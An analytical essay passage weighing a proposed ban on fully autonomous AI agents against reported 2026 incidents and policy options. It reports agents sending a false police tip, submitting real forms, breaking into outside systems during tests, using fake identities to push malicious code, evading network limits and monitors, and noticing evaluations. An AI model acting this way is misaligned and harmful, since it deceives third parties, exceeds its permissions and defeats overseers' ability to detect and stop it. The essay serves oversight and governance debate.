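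To support the first premise, they collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and listed 14 values that agents might affect. They then considered what happens to each value as an agent gets more autonomy. Privacy, safety and security suffer. Efficiency could rise or fall, since an accurate agent saves its user more time the more it does alone, while an inaccurate one leaves her a longer chain of errors to correct. They reasoned about what could happen, but did not measure how often agents with more or less autonomy cause harm.

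### What counts as "fully autonomous"?

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool and how to use it. At the fourth, where the refund agent belongs, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

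By that test, any coding agent that runs the programs it writes is fully autonomous, and it would be hard to argue that such agents have "no clear benefit". But Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox would presumably not count, though its builders may wrongly believe they have confined it.

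Both definitions also miss some agents that nobody controls. Suppose the lamp shop's owner gave the refund agent unlimited access to the business's bank account and never checked on it again. The agent could empty the account, yet it would still be at the fourth level because it uses tools that programmers wrote. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn about agents with access to a bank account. The danger comes from the missing limits and the owner's inattention, regardless of who wrote the code.

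A definition based on control would work better. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. On this definition, an agent could work for weeks without asking for approval and still be under control. The manager who caps refunds and audits a sample of them would be in control if her caps hold and her stop button works.

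Supporters of full autonomy say it could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such AI, people should still keep some control over it. None of the supposed benefits obviously depends on people being unable to stop the system, so the third premise looks strong under the control-based definition.

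### Is a person the better safeguard?

Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error.

This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear war. But those people had a second source of information and good reason to doubt the first. Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, had much less evidence, and an automated check did far better on the same commands. Giving that check control would have reduced the risk. The first premise therefore fails if "control" means approving each action. It is more plausible if "control" means the power to set limits, investigate what an agent did and stop it, because an automated check can work alongside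 these powers.

### Would rivals build them anyway?

A company or country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. The Trump administration takes this view of AI development in general and sees slowing down as handing the lead to China, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

This objection is about whether restraint would work, so it is not a reason to doubt the premises. It is also weaker for agents that nobody controls than for AI in general, because an agent that its builders can't direct or stop is of doubtful use to them and would endanger them too. The pressure to reduce oversight in smaller steps is stronger. A company that drops one check gets its work done slightly faster, and it can always justify this by assuming that the other checks are enough.

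International agreement could relieve some of that pressure. According to dpa-AFX, when 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must remain under human direction, the UN Secretary-General noted a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. An agreement would have little effect on the race without the United States and China. Their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

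### The false police tip

Documented failures test the premises better than imagined ones. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and the company's own use.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude sent the police a message written as if by a witness who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

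Claude sent the tip to the police department on July 18, during the exercise. It ended up as spam and never reached the department's crime center. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and the department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by blocking form submissions during the exercise.

In some of the other cases, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. Other models worked around restrictions to get data or finish a calculation. Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, and says that many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. There might have been fewer such cases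 if the agents had an easy way to report that they couldn't do a task.

Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal, which seems right for the cases it has described. The time it took to find the tip is more worrying. A false tip in a spam folder is much easier to overlook than the 13-hour outage that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused in December 2025 by deleting a live environment. An expert cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed. This is hard to check but plausible, since Anthropic expects to disclose new cases as it scans more transcripts.

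### Agents that left their test environments

The more serious failures of 2026 happened in tests of models' hacking ability. Testers often run models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out what the models can do.

Models in Anthropic's tests were instructed to attack practice targets in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, left them connected. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. A scan of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four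 models*.

Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented these attacks by checking the connection before the tests began. The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until July 23, the same day it stopped all its cyber evaluations. According to Mint, one unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was a real organization. Anthropic found this encouraging but said it needed more testing to be sure.

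People noticed much sooner in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. During a July evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software outside the test and used fake identities to win people's approval. Human reviewers blocked the change, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. Researchers halted the run after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

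These reviewers did far better than the testers who approved dangerous commands. They were presumably looking at one proposal from a stranger, could refuse it, and didn't need to get it finished. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that human judgment can be an important safeguard, though it is only one case.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mistaken beliefs about whether the targets were real therefore explain only part of the behavior. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially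 prominent in Mythos 5.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did more damage over a longer period. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July they got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's researchers noticed some of the activity and cut off one means of communication, but the agents reportedly found another, according to Eastern Eye. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents.

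### Did too much autonomy cause the failures?

The incidents support the first premise in one respect, because the harm depended on what the agents could reach. An agent with no route to the internet could not have attacked anybody outside its test. But the incidents don't show that having a person approve every action would have helped, since nobody could have read the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged.

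None of these companies seems to have intended to give its agents free access to other people's systems, so a ban on deliberately building agents without limits would not have prevented any of the incidents. Mitchell and colleagues, however, object to agents that are *capable* of running code beyond their limits. Taken literally, their ban would cover some of the leading models of 2026, which makes it much more drastic than it may have seemed in 2025.

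The incidents give less support to the premise about permanent harm, since none is known to have caused a death. They are also weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Anthropic pointed out that AISI's test did not reflect its standard products, because the normal safeguards were off. The false tip and the unwanted forms are more relevant to everyday agents, although at the shop the same fault would probably result in an email to the wrong customer.

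Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, described three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the OpenAI incident. The panel drew an immediate lesson about lapses in basic cybersecurity, which companies can fix, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

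An Anthropic experiment gives this concern some support. ITmedia's Japanese report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* says the company trained a model on 80 of its real training exercises in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not behaved this badly before the training, and neither had Anthropic's released models. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad exercises for the experiment, but it had also found cheating, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of the exercises it used in practice.

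After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added an automatic check that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When Anthropic later tested a wider set of checks on the cases in its October report, the checks blocked every one. This is a good result, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behavior.

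### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

These checks work only if software or people can tell what an agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this "monitorability" and defines it as how far we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors are often AI models themselves. They may review an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while it works, or both.

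AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), presented as a survey of the whole field, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might become less effective. In December, AISI published the results of tests on models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

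凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the December report, gives some of the figures. AISI used math problems to measure how much models can do without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

In another test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

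The model was running without its usual safeguards and had instructions to escape, so these results show what it could do, not what it tends to do. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, particularly when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported lower monitorability in their recent models.

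Evaluating an agent before its release is also becoming harder. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in its reasoning whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its good behavior during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already warned in its *Preliminary Report* that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. This second claim is fairly weak on its own, because nobody can guarantee that a new employee will follow instructions either. The lack of reliable methods is more important,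 because employers do have methods for managing staff that work most of the time.

The panel consists of 40 scientists from 37 countries. Its other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, so the warning probably isn't just the view of a few pessimists. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act.

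### A ban

The case for a ban is strongest if monitoring keeps getting worse, if agents gain the power to do permanent harm, and if people would give up little by keeping control. It would be weaker if researchers found a way to verify in advance that an agent will stay within its limits, a goal that Mitchell and colleagues list among their priorities.

A regulator would also need a definition it could apply before anything went wrong. A narrow ban might cover agents that their operators can't stop, in settings where a mistake could kill people. This would be close to the Pro-Human AI Declaration's demand for prompt shutdown, and it is hard to think of a useful product it would rule out. A ban on every agent capable of escaping its limits would rule out far more useful products, and regulators might have to test an agent to learn whether the ban covered it.

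### Limits by risk and reversibility

Limits that depend on the action are easier to introduce, because nobody has to decide whether an agent is "fully" autonomous. According to AISI's primer, the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and the stakes of the task.

One possible rule would let agents read public websites but require permission to submit anything to them. It would have stopped the false police tip and the unwanted government forms. It would not have stopped a model from reading data that it should have paid for, and it would slow down any agent that shops for its user. It would also fail against an agent that could get around it.

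The case for this policy is stronger when people can judge in advance which actions are dangerous or irreversible, and when the limits hold if an agent tests them. People can make that judgment for many ordinary business tasks, so this seems the best of the four policies for the refund agent. For the most capable models, it is doubtful that the limits would hold. In response to the summer's incidents, the UK's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, because detecting an incident afterwards is not enough.

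### Autonomy earned through a record

An agent could also start with tight limits and gain more freedom as it proves reliable, as the Singapore Consensus allows. This works best if its mistakes do little harm, people find them quickly, and the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Refunds of €45 come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

A convincing record takes a long time to build when failures are rare. The six bad runs that Anthropic first found among 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. The true risk was probably higher in runs with an open internet connection, since an agent without one could not fail in this way. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. An agent would therefore need about 70,500 clean runs to show that its rate is below one in 23,500. At 2,000 refund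 decisions a week, the lamp shop would reach that number after about 35 weeks, and by then its supplier might well have replaced the model.

A record also includes only failures that somebody has found. For 72 days, the run that produced the false police tip would have counted as a success. A record also can't justify taking a risk for the first time if the first failure might be a catastrophe.

### Slower deployment

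TechRadar reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks. Anthropic has called for governments and companies to create a legal, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development. It distinguishes this from a single company putting safety before speed, which would not stop competitors from putting speed first.

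Slowing down makes sense if safeguards would catch up in the meantime. Anthropic's new checks suggest that some can improve within a few months. But if more capable models are harder to monitor, delaying their release won't help much unless companies also get better at monitoring or slow development itself. The case for slowing down would be weaker if rivals ignored the agreement, or if researchers learned to build safeguards mainly by watching agents in ordinary use.

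Slower releases would also do nothing about agents used inside the companies that build them, where several of the worst incidents happened. In a letter to the British prime minister on November 30, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. According to Inc. Russia, the letter says that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave more of the checking to other AI systems. AISI's leaders acknowledge that they don't know when or by how much AI development will speed up. They plan to publish draft standards for monitoring and for automated research, but companies would be free to ignore them.
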